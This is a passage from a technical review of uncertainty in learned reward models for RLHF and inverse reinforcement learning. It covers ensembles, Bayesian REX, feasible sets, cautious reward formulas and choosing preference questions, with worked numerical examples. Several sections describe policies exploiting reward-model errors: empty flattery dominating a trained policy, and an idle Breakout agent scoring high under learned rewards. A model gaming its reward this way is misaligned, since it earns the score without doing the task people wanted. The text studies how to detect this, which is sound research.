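The researchers suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty mainly near the boundary between good and bad answers. A policy can move far from that boundary, into a region where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A developer who inspected only one of the five models would often have been wrong about which answer another would score highest. But inspecting any one of them could have revealed the preference for long summaries, which a search for disagreements would have missed because all five shared it.

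### Ten scoring heads on one language model

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* seems to offer further evidence that reward models trained on the same data disagree. Prompt constants could account for some of the spread in its ten models' scores, but not all of it, because the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially from model to model.

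Differences in scale remain a possible cause. Suppose three models score the preferred answer 2, 4 and 6 points above the alternative. The gaps have a variance of 4, but all three models rank the two answers in the same order. The experiment would be more informative if it included each model's accuracy and how often the models ranked answers differently.

The ten models were also not fully independent, because they shared every layer except the last. The researchers trained one complete reward model, froze everything except its final scoring layer, and added nine more scoring layers alongside it. Each scoring layer, or head, computes a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers. Comparing the heads therefore can't show how much a reward model changes when the layers beneath are retrained, so the measured disagreement could be too small.

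Short training could have the opposite effect. The heads trained for 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell towards zero. The optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so a typical weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. Random starting weights in a layer of this kind are often at least that large, so some of the disagreement may be left over from them.

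The researchers used the heads to train GPT-2 more cautiously, with a stronger penalty for changing the probability of answers on which the heads disagreed. Of the 80 policies trained this way, 5 per cent did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29 per cent of the 80 trained with the ordinary method. But all 160 runs used the average of the same ten heads as the reward, so they don't show whether different heads would train different policies. The cautious method also measured disagreement from raw scores, so harmless constant differences between the heads' scores on a prompt could have made it too cautious.

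### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models trained on the same preference data can still score answers differently if they are built on different language models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

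The lowest scores differed as well. The Gemma model gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave many of them to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, another fault that comparing the two would not reveal.

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), notes that this pair had the same preference data. It also tested the pattern more widely, using 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists associate with either "agency" (such as success and skill) or "communion" (such as love and friendship). Reward models built on Llama tended to rank agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The difference was medium-sized.

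These public models also differed in developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted as they varied the source and amount of preference data.

They found the origin of the difference in the language models themselves. Before any reward training, Llama already gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma did. The mathematics of RLHF allows a direct comparison, because any two language models π₁ and π₂ imply a reward that would turn the first into the second:

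r(x, y) = c(x) + β × log(π₂(y | x) ÷ π₁(y | x)).

If π₂ gives "freedom" a probability of 40 per cent and π₁ gives it 10 per cent, the implied reward for that word is 1.39β, plus the prompt constant. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios without affecting what either model writes, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the token's average probability. On this measure, "freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 comparisons from Gemma to Llama, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

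This is good evidence that a reward model's preferences don't come only from the judges. A developer who sees "freedom" at the top of the list may be seeing a preference that came from Llama. But the tests used one-word answers to very broad questions, where preference data probably provide little guidance. The effect on a policy that writes whole paragraphs about ordinary topics could be much smaller.

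### How well accuracy predicts a policy's quality

Experiments that vary the training data can show how much a developer learns from a reward model's accuracy, though not what a change of seed would do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 pairs.

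They trained a policy on each reward model and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

A policy's score is its gain in true reward from the start, divided by the gain of a policy trained on the true reward, measured from the same start.

More accurate copies generally produced better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But copies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

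Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_r for the true scores and σ for the noise. Their formula for accuracy then simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ_r ÷ σ) ÷ π,

and each extra point of learned score is worth, on average,

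σ_r² ÷ (σ_r² + σ²)

points of true reward. With equal amounts of signal and noise, accuracy is 75 per cent and each extra point is worth half a point. A developer could then read the value of a higher score straight from the accuracy.

The experimental results didn't match this rule closely. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward, selecting more aggressively by the other models' scores caused almost no decline in the true score. When a model with 15 per cent of its labels flipped served as the true reward, the true score declined when selecting by nearly any of the copies, including some with similar accuracy. The copies' errors evidently had patterns beyond independent noise, which a policy could exploit.

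Accuracy was more informative when the researchers measured it on answers like those the trained policy would give. For reinforcement learning, the best test compared highly ranked answers with average ones. For best-of-n selection, which changes the policy less, comparing average answers with poor ones worked better.

A reward model can have a small error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, as Fluri and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For example, suppose one answer in 10,000 is empty flattery, and a reward model wrongly gives it the highest score. Only about one random comparison in 5,000 includes such an answer, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Under the RLHF formula, however, flattery will make up half the trained policy's answers once its score exceeds the other answers' by 9.2β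 (0.92 points if β is 0.1), because exp(9.2) is about 10,000.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still differ as training signals. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores across the answers a policy is likely to give. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

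Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often and almost never gives a terrible answer, C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.9 and −1. Both rank the answers with perfect accuracy and use the same range, but the variance of the policy's rewards is 0.25 under the first and 0.0025 under the second. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average. A scores 0.5 above average under the first model and 0.05 above it under the second, so the initial push towards A is ten times weaker under the second.

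Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

1 ÷ (reward variance)^(1/3).

A hundredfold drop in variance makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and changes slowly, so training can't leave the flat region quickly.

To test this, they used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its judgements. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. The table shows some of them after the researchers put all the scores on the same scale:

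| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact ranking, narrow gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate model with narrow gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the improvement from learned rewards levelled off sooner than with the true reward and could reverse. After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These are only rough estimates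 because so few reward models were compared.

Accuracy matters more for best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, including the pair that favoured "love" and "freedom", which score 88.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench. None of the four produced the best result for every policy. The least accurate one had the highest variance, and training with it raised its own score the most but did not produce the highest true reward.

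A developer who reads a reward model therefore also needs to know which answers the policy tends to give. If nearly all of them fall into the same leaf of a reward tree, they get the same reward, and the policy learns almost nothing from them. This may be one reason Kalra and Brown's agents did better on Atari with the soft output, which can vary within a leaf.

### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

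A reward model can also work for one agent and fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a reward alongside an agent they call the sampler, using preferences between examples of the sampler's behaviour. The true reward determined those preferences. They then froze the learned reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored both agents on the true reward.

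One experiment used HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal has to run. It varied how long the sampler practised between rounds of judgements while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Ten rewards were learned at each setting, and five new agents were trained on each reward. More practice made the samplers better but the new agents worse.

This is probably because a well-trained sampler produces mostly good running, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from flailing to running, which an untrained agent has to learn first. The CartPole policy that failed from the edge of the track had a similar problem, since its reward came from data that barely covered its starting position.

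A simpler task shows how seeds affect the results. An agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. Samplers rarely visited the other room, so the learned rewards there were mostly guesswork, and some neural networks gave a few spots in it a higher reward than anything in the correct room. Some new agents trained on a single network did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When trained on the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler, because averaging reduced the falsely high rewards.

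McKinney and colleagues caution that these tasks are simple and that the effect of extra practice did not appear in the two-room task. The results still weaken the common argument that a learned reward is sound because the agent trained with it behaves well. Anyone who inspected the two-room reward could have found a false peak that the sampler's good behaviour hid.

### Predicting behaviour from two reward models

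If reward models can train different policies, a developer would like to know what a new one will change before paying for a training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, offer a method. The developer samples answers from the current policy, scores them with both reward models and calculates

predicted change in a feature = κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score).

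The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature gain more from the switch than other answers to the same prompt. The constant κ reflects how far training moves the policy. Prompt constants have no effect because the method compares only answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a developer replaces the length reward capped at 500 words with the uncapped one. If the policy writes answers of 300 and 400 words, both rewards score them the same, and the predicted change is zero. If it writes answers of 400 and 600 words equally often, the longer one gains a point from the switch and the shorter one gains nothing. The covariance is then 0.5, and the answers should get longer. The two rewards can therefore train identical behaviour until some answers exceed 500 words.

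In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model on one fixed set of pairs, with the same base model, seed and order of examples. They changed only the labels, to raise or lower the reward for headers, lists and other features. They then continued training six policies with eight altered reward models and one unaltered copy, 54 runs in all. Answer length ran out of control in two of the eight cases, which they excluded under a rule set in advance. In the other six, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It also explained 82 per cent of the variation in headers, lists and length.

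They compared the covariance method with a forecast closer to what a person learns by inspecting a reward model. They deleted a feature from an answer without changing anything else and recorded how much the score fell. Forecasts based on these drops explained only 50 per cent of the variation. For length, they explained 7 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the covariance method. When a reward model gave more credit for headers, the longer answers that contained them also scored higher, so someone who knew exactly how much a header added to the score could still have missed that the policy would write more.

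The same method worked on three real replacements for the reward model, where it explained 66 per cent of the changes with the constants already fixed. It was less reliable for predicting whether answers would get better. A policy's "rent" is the amount by which its reward model overrates it compared with stronger judges. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the six alterations by their effect on rent had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, although the real replacements kept their order.

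This experiment shows that a developer who also has samples from the policy can often predict the effect of a known difference between two reward models, at least for a while. It can't show how much policies vary when only the seed changes, because the altered reward models were different by design.

### Identical behaviour from different policies

Agents can also differ internally while behaving the same. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks, changing only the random seed, to drive a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks learned by copying an expert's choices, so the experiment involved no reward model.

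Where passengers appear is partly random, so watching a few trips can't prove that two policies behave identically. The researchers instead used a program that calculates every situation a policy can reach and the probability of each outcome. They found that 82 of the 100 policies behaved identically and always finished all five jobs.

These 82 policies differed modestly in how much they relied on each of the taxi's inputs. Some were more sensitive to the remaining fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, and for others it was the reverse. But in the examples that the researchers list, the policies were always most sensitive to whether the task was over, and whether a passenger was on board always ranked fifth.

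For the original task, this supports the view that multiplicity can be harmless, since it makes no difference which of the 82 policies drives the taxi. But when the researchers asked five of them to complete more jobs, their chances of success diverged:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
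| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Letting the five policies vote on each action worked for seven jobs but failed completely at eight. The researchers did not show that the differences in sensitivity caused the different results, so a developer could not have used the rankings to choose the second policy. The developer would have had to test the policies on the longer task to find out which would last longest.

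## Describing the set of plausible rewards when it cannot be listed

Gross and colleagues could test their five taxi policies one at a time. Infinitely many rewards usually fit a set of judgements, so a developer can't test each one or list them all the way TreeFARMS lists small classification trees.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's length, in hundreds of words, and its number of sources. The weight on length is a and the weight on sourcing is b. The developer has three comparisons, all free of errors:

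| Preferred answer's lead in length | Preferred answer's lead in sources | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a + b > 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2a > b |
| −1 | 2 | 2b > a |

Together, these conditions require both weights to be positive and b/a to be between 0.5 and 2. Any weights that meet these requirements rank all three pairs correctly, so based on these judgements, an extra source is worth between 50 and 200 extra words.

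But these rewards disagree about a new pair in which one answer is 300 words longer and has two fewer sources. The longer answer scores higher if 3a > 2b, so it wins when the ratio b/a is below 1.5 and loses when it is above 1.5. Repeating the same three comparisons would not resolve the disagreement, because error-free judges would give the same answers again.

A developer can keep track of uncertainty about the reward by sampling from the set of plausible rewards, writing down the inequalities that define the set, or training several reward models and comparing the rewards they learn.

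### Sampling rewards from a posterior

A posterior gives each reward a probability based on how well it predicts the judgements and how plausible it seemed beforehand (the prior). The prior can matter a lot when data are scarce. Suppose the developer rules out every reward that gets a comparison wrong and fixes a + b at 1. If all remaining values of b are equally likely, 80 per cent of the rewards score the longer answer higher. If all ratios between 0.5 and 2 are equally likely instead, the same judgements give 67 per cent.

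Most methods also allow for judges' mistakes. Suppose the developer uses the Bradley-Terry formula, fixes a² + b² at 1 and treats all directions as equally likely beforehand. A reward for length alone, which gets one of the three comparisons wrong, is still about half as probable as equal weights. If the developer collects each comparison ten times with the same result, the length-only reward becomes about 1,500 times less probable than equal weights.

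*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, a method that draws such samples for Atari games. The researchers rank twelve recordings of mediocre play by game score, which gives 66 preference pairs. They train a neural network to summarise each moment of play in 64 numbers, using the rankings and tasks that need no reward, such as working out which action the player took between two frames. They then freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers.

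Next, the method takes a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, it changes the weights slightly and calculates how probable the new weights make the 66 preferences. If this probability is higher than before, the method accepts the change. If it is lower, the method accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new figure to the old one, so it accepts a change that halves the figure half the time. Over a long walk, the share of steps spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability.

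The walk is fast because the method sums the 64 numbers for each recording only once. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations must solve the whole task again for each sample, which would take more than ten hours each time on these games.

To evaluate a policy, the researchers run it 100 times, average its totals for the 64 numbers, and calculate its return under every sampled reward. They report the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, which the policy exceeds under 95 per cent of the sampled rewards.

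### A policy that never releases the ball

In Breakout, the player has to release a ball before scoring any points. Brown and colleagues compared six policies. They partly trained four of them, A to D, on the true game score and fully trained a fifth on the most probable sampled reward. The sixth policy never released the ball.

| Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
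| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| B | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| C | 10.6 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On average, the policy that never released the ball scored about three times as high as D. A likely reason is that better players survive longer, so many rewards that fit the rankings give a little for every step, and this policy lasted 7,000 steps without doing anything. Its 5th percentile was much weaker, though still higher than A's.

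However, a developer who rejected policies with a low 5th percentile would also have rejected the best one. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because the best recording scored only 32 points. None of the recordings showed anyone reaching the upper rows of bricks, so hitting those bricks could be good under some sampled rewards and bad under others. A low 5th percentile therefore shows that a policy does badly under some plausible rewards, but not that those rewards are correct.

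The researchers then added one recording from each of the two disputed policies, ranking the successful one above the original twelve and the idle one below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the successful policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

The check gave a clearer warning in an earlier version of the work. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) found that the idle policy in Breakout had the highest mean (6,256.2) and the lowest 5th percentile (−134.9). The policy trained on the most probable reward had a 5th percentile of 75.7, so this time the check would not have rejected it. That version learned its features from the rankings alone and let the idle policy run for 99,994 steps. The different results suggest that the check is sensitive to such choices.

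In Seaquest, another game in the 2020 tests, the check failed completely. A policy that did nothing had a 5th percentile of 842.5, while none of the partly trained policies exceeded 25.4. Nearly every sampled reward favoured the idle policy, so looking at the pessimistic end of the posterior did not help.

A test in Space Invaders supports the explanation that long survival inflates the predictions. One person hid behind a barrier without shooting, and another shot only aliens in two columns. The person who hid had a true score of 0, against 315 for the other, but survived longer and had the higher 5th-percentile prediction, 39.0 against 25.9. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the order reversed, with 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting.

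They note that their bounds are safe only if the 64 features capture what matters, the random walk has explored the posterior properly, and the preferences are accurate.

### Describing the set by inequalities

In the two-weight example, the inequalities describe the set exactly. Fixing a + b at 3 removes harmless differences in scale, and the good rewards then lie on the line segment between the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). At either end, one of the three comparisons becomes a tie.

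The gap between two answers' scores is largest at one end of this line and smallest at the other, so a developer can cover the infinitely many rewards on the line by checking only the two ends. For the answer with 300 more words and two fewer sources, the gap is +4 at one end and −1 at the other, so the judgements don't determine which answer scores higher. For an answer with 300 more words and one fewer source, the gaps are +5 and +1, so every good reward scores the longer answer higher.

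Researchers call such a set the feasible set. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. A reward is then feasible if no policy could earn more of it than the expert does:

best possible return under the reward − expert's return under the reward = 0.

This definition needs no prior and no formula for noise. If the expert is optimal, the set contains the true reward. But a single mistake can exclude the true reward or leave the set empty. For example, no weighted sum satisfies all ten comparisons between factual answers, because two of the comparisons conflict. A posterior handles such a conflict better, because a wrong prediction makes a reward less probable without ruling it out.

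Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that learning the feasible set can be impractical in large problems. To see why, suppose an expert chooses between a long and a short answer to each of a million prompts. The reward gives θ points for a long answer and none for a short one, with θ between −1 and 1. If the expert always chooses the long answer, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert chooses the short answer to one prompt, only θ = 0 is feasible, because any other value would make at least one choice a mistake. A developer who has seen 999,999 of the choices, all of them long, can't tell which set is correct.

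The number of observations needed can grow with the number of situations the expert might face, even when the reward depends on a single known feature. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that this problem disappears if the developer already knows what the expert would do in every situation, but developers seldom know this. Another difficulty is that no program can output all the members of an infinite set.

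A fixed collection of recordings may also never show what some actions lead to. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore estimate an inner and an outer set of rewards. With high probability, every reward in the inner set is feasible, meaning that it fits the expert's behaviour, and every reward outside the outer set is not. A developer can check a candidate reward against both sets, but the data can't show whether a reward in the outer set but not the inner one is feasible.

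### Testing one reward for compatibility

*Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati and colleagues, responds to these limits by measuring how badly a reward fits. The measure is still the best possible return minus the expert's return, but the difference no longer has to be zero.

Suppose an expert who can choose a muffin, a cake or soup takes the muffin. Neither of these rewards is feasible, because both make cake the best choice:

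| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly compatible | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Incompatible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The feasible set excludes both rewards, but their shortfalls show that the top one explains the expert's choice much better. In the example with a million prompts, if the expert gave a single short answer, a reward with θ = 1 has an average shortfall of only one millionth of a point.

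The developer no longer tries to describe the whole set. They submit one reward and a threshold, and the algorithm answers yes or no. Before it sees the reward, the algorithm explores the environment to learn what actions lead to. It then estimates the expert's return from the recordings, calculates the best possible return from what it learned, and subtracts. In problems where both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in d known features, the number of exploratory runs it needs is at most roughly proportional to

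H⁵ × d² ÷ ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the allowed error in the shortfall. The number of situations does not appear, so the method can work even when there are infinitely many. The algorithm may misjudge a reward only if its true shortfall is within ε of the threshold.

This would suit a developer who has a readable reward, such as a small tree, and wants to know whether it is consistent with an expert's behaviour. But a small shortfall doesn't mean an agent trained on the reward will behave like the expert. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for cake and 1 for soup also has a shortfall of 0.01. An agent trained on it would choose soup, while an agent trained on the nearly compatible reward in the table would choose cake. A reward that gives every option the same score has no shortfall, although it gives an agent no basis for choosing between them.

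### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Experts also make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend feasible sets to several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. For each demonstrator, the developer states the largest shortfall they think possible. A reward stays in the set only if, for every demonstrator,

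best possible return − demonstrator's return ≤ stated shortfall.

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of plausible rewards can shrink but never grow. It is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough stated shortfall and spends enough time in situations that no earlier demonstrator visited.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one. From the set of feasible rewards, the researchers chose the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy. They then measured how far the truly best policy scored below the maximum possible under that reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fits a single reward to all the data improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards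 to whatever people do often, and most demonstrators walked past most portals.

A language model experiment gave a similar but weaker result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The standard method averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

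Both experiments test only the reward the researchers selected, not the whole set. For the language model, they also replaced the strict inequalities with penalties and trained one scoring function, so a developer would again end up with a single model. The guarantee also depends on the stated shortfalls, because the set may exclude the true reward if a developer states one that is too small. Kim and colleagues treat unknown shortfalls as settings to tune, and acknowledge that constant rewards remain in the set unless the developer adds further conditions.

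### What a few trained models can miss

An ensemble is the easiest of these options because a developer only has to train the same kind of model several times. But its members may not cover the range of plausible rewards.

Suppose the weights of five models are drawn independently and uniformly from the line between (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each model has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the answer with 300 more words and two fewer sources. There is about a 33 per cent chance that all five will prefer it. In that case, the developer will see no sign that the judgements leave open which answer is better.

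Real training could do worse, because models trained the same way may not spread evenly over the plausible rewards. With long enough training on the three comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the weights towards equality from any starting point, because equal weights give the closest comparison the widest margin. All the models would then prefer the longer answer, and adding more models would not reveal that other plausible rewards disagree.

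Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five neural networks. In Breakout, the ensemble's 5th percentile was lower for policy D (−2,140.0) than for policy A (−506.3), although D's true score was more than twenty times A's. In Seaquest, however, the ensemble correctly ranked the idle policy far below all the others, whereas Bayesian REX ranked it highest. A method with a clearer mathematical basis can therefore still be worse at identifying a bad policy if its features are poor.

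### Training a policy cautiously

A developer who has samples or an ensemble still needs to give the policy a single score for each answer. Earlier ensemble methods used the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula:

cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r ÷ β)).

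The average is over the plausible rewards r for the answer. The derivation assumes an opponent who wants the answer to score badly. The opponent can make the lower rewards more probable, but incurs a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the probabilities move away from the originals. The opponent's best move is to multiply the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula gives the resulting score, including the penalty.

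For example, take five rewards spaced evenly along the line between (2, 1) and (1, 2). One candidate answer has 300 more words and two fewer sources than an ordinary answer, while another has 100 more words and the same number of sources. The five rewards give the much longer answer leads of 4, 2.75, 1.5, 0.25 and −1 over the ordinary one. They give the slightly longer answer leads of 2, 1.75, 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Both average 1.5, but the cautious reward separates them:

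| β | Much longer, fewer sources | Slightly longer, same sources |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large (the average) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | 1.15 |
| Close to zero (the lowest score) | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The example measures scores from the ordinary answer so that harmless prompt constants don't count as disagreement.

If the plausible scores follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to

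cautious reward = mean − variance ÷ (2β).

Hahami and colleagues recommend this version as the default for small ensembles because it needs only the mean and the variance. They also point out that it can go badly wrong when β is small. With β at 0.1, it gives the much longer answer a score of about −18, although the lowest of the five rewards is −1. Estimates of the variance are also poor in small ensembles. For bell-shaped scores, the typical error with five members is about 71 per cent of the variance, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 200 members.

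Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself imply caution. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian way of averaging over rewards gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. This version raises the score of disputed answers, so the much longer answer gets 2.73 when β is 1. Choosing the cautious version is the developer's decision, based on the expectation that the policy will exploit errors in the reward.

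The cautious formula also scores each answer separately, so it can value a policy lower than any plausible reward would. Suppose a policy gives two kinds of answer equally often. One kind has 300 more words and two fewer sources than an ordinary answer, and the other has 200 fewer words and three more sources. The policy averages 1.5 points more than ordinary answers under every reward on the line, because the effects of the uncertain weights cancel. But each kind of answer has a lowest score of −1 across those rewards, so the most cautious version of the formula values the policy at −1. Bayesian REX avoids this problem by calculating a whole policy's return under one reward at a time.

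The account by Hahami and colleagues is mathematical and includes no experiments. Its practical value depends on calibration, which means the models must disagree most where they are most likely to be wrong. Ordinary training makes this harder because it treats a judge who is 51 per cent sure the same as one who is 99 per cent sure. When all the models share an error, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with lists, the variance is small and the formula subtracts almost nothing.

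### What a person can still read

The two-weight set is as easy to read as a single reward and more informative. A developer who reads one reward with equal weights learns that this model treats a source as worth 100 words, but the set shows that the judgements are consistent with any value from 50 to 200. The average of the set also has equal weights, so a developer who read only the average would have no reason to expect disagreement about the new pair.

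This kind of summary becomes difficult with more features, because the number of corners a developer would have to check can grow very quickly. The weights in Bayesian REX also apply to 64 unnamed features. Brown and colleagues could see that some of the features in Enduro, a racing game, rose when the player passed another car, but a list of 64 ranges would mean little to most readers.

A developer who cannot list the set can still work out specific facts about it. If the inequalities that define the set are known, a computer can find the largest and smallest score gap for any pair of answers without listing the rewards. With samples, the developer can count how many rewards score each answer higher, then read a few from each side to find out why they differ. Reading them matters because a number alone may not show whether a warning is real. In the Breakout result, the 5th percentile of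 −370.2 was a false alarm about an excellent policy. If the features had names, someone who read the rewards behind that number might have found that they penalised hitting the upper bricks, and could have dismissed them.

Cautious training produces another function to read, and it may not resemble any member of the set. In the two-weight example, suppose the policy trains on the lowest score that any plausible reward gives to each answer. Writing L and S for an answer's lead over the ordinary answer in length and sources, that score is the smaller of 2L + S and L + 2S, which equals

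L + S + the smaller of L and S.

This rule favours answers that improve length and sourcing together. An answer that leads by 2 on both measures scores 6, while one that leads by 4 on one measure and 0 on the other scores 4. With equal weights, the two answers would tie. The preference for balance comes from the developer's caution, so a person who read every weighted sum in the set would not find it.

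## Asking people further questions to rule out rewards

Cautious training leaves the set of plausible rewards unchanged. A developer can also shrink the set by asking people more questions, and disagreements among the rewards help show which questions to ask.

In the two-weight example, three comparisons left every ratio b/a between 0.5 and 2 possible, where a is the weight on length and b the weight on sourcing. Suppose the developer now asks someone to compare two answers that differ by (1, −1), so one is 100 words longer and has one fewer source. The longer answer scores higher if a is greater than b. If we draw each reward as an arrow, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the plausible rewards point between 27 and 63 degrees above the horizontal. The new question splits that range at 45 degrees, so either reply rules out half of it.

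Only one of the two possible replies to the new question would settle the pair still in dispute, which differs by (3, −2). The longer answer wins that pair whenever b/a is below 1.5. If the judge picks the longer answer in the new question, b/a must be between 0.5 and 1, so the longer answer also wins the disputed pair without a further question. If the judge picks the better-sourced answer, b/a is between 1 and 2, and either answer could still win the disputed pair.

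### Choosing a question by information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question whose reply should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. Let p be the probability, under one plausible reward, that the judge picks the first answer. Then

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p),

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

with both averages taken over the plausible rewards. H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. H(average of p) is the developer's uncertainty about the reply, and the average of H(p) is how unsure the judge would be even if the developer knew the reward. A good question is therefore hard for the developer to predict but easy for the judge to answer.

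An earlier method, volume removal, handled the judge's uncertainty badly. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Asking whether the judge prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its highest score to showing the same behaviour twice. Information gain gives that question a score of zero, because both answers are equally likely whichever reward is correct.

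The two-weight example has the same problem. Fix a + b at 3 and treat all the plausible rewards as equally likely. The gains in bits are then:

| Longer answer's lead in words | Sources it lacks | Judge who never errs | Bradley-Terry judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

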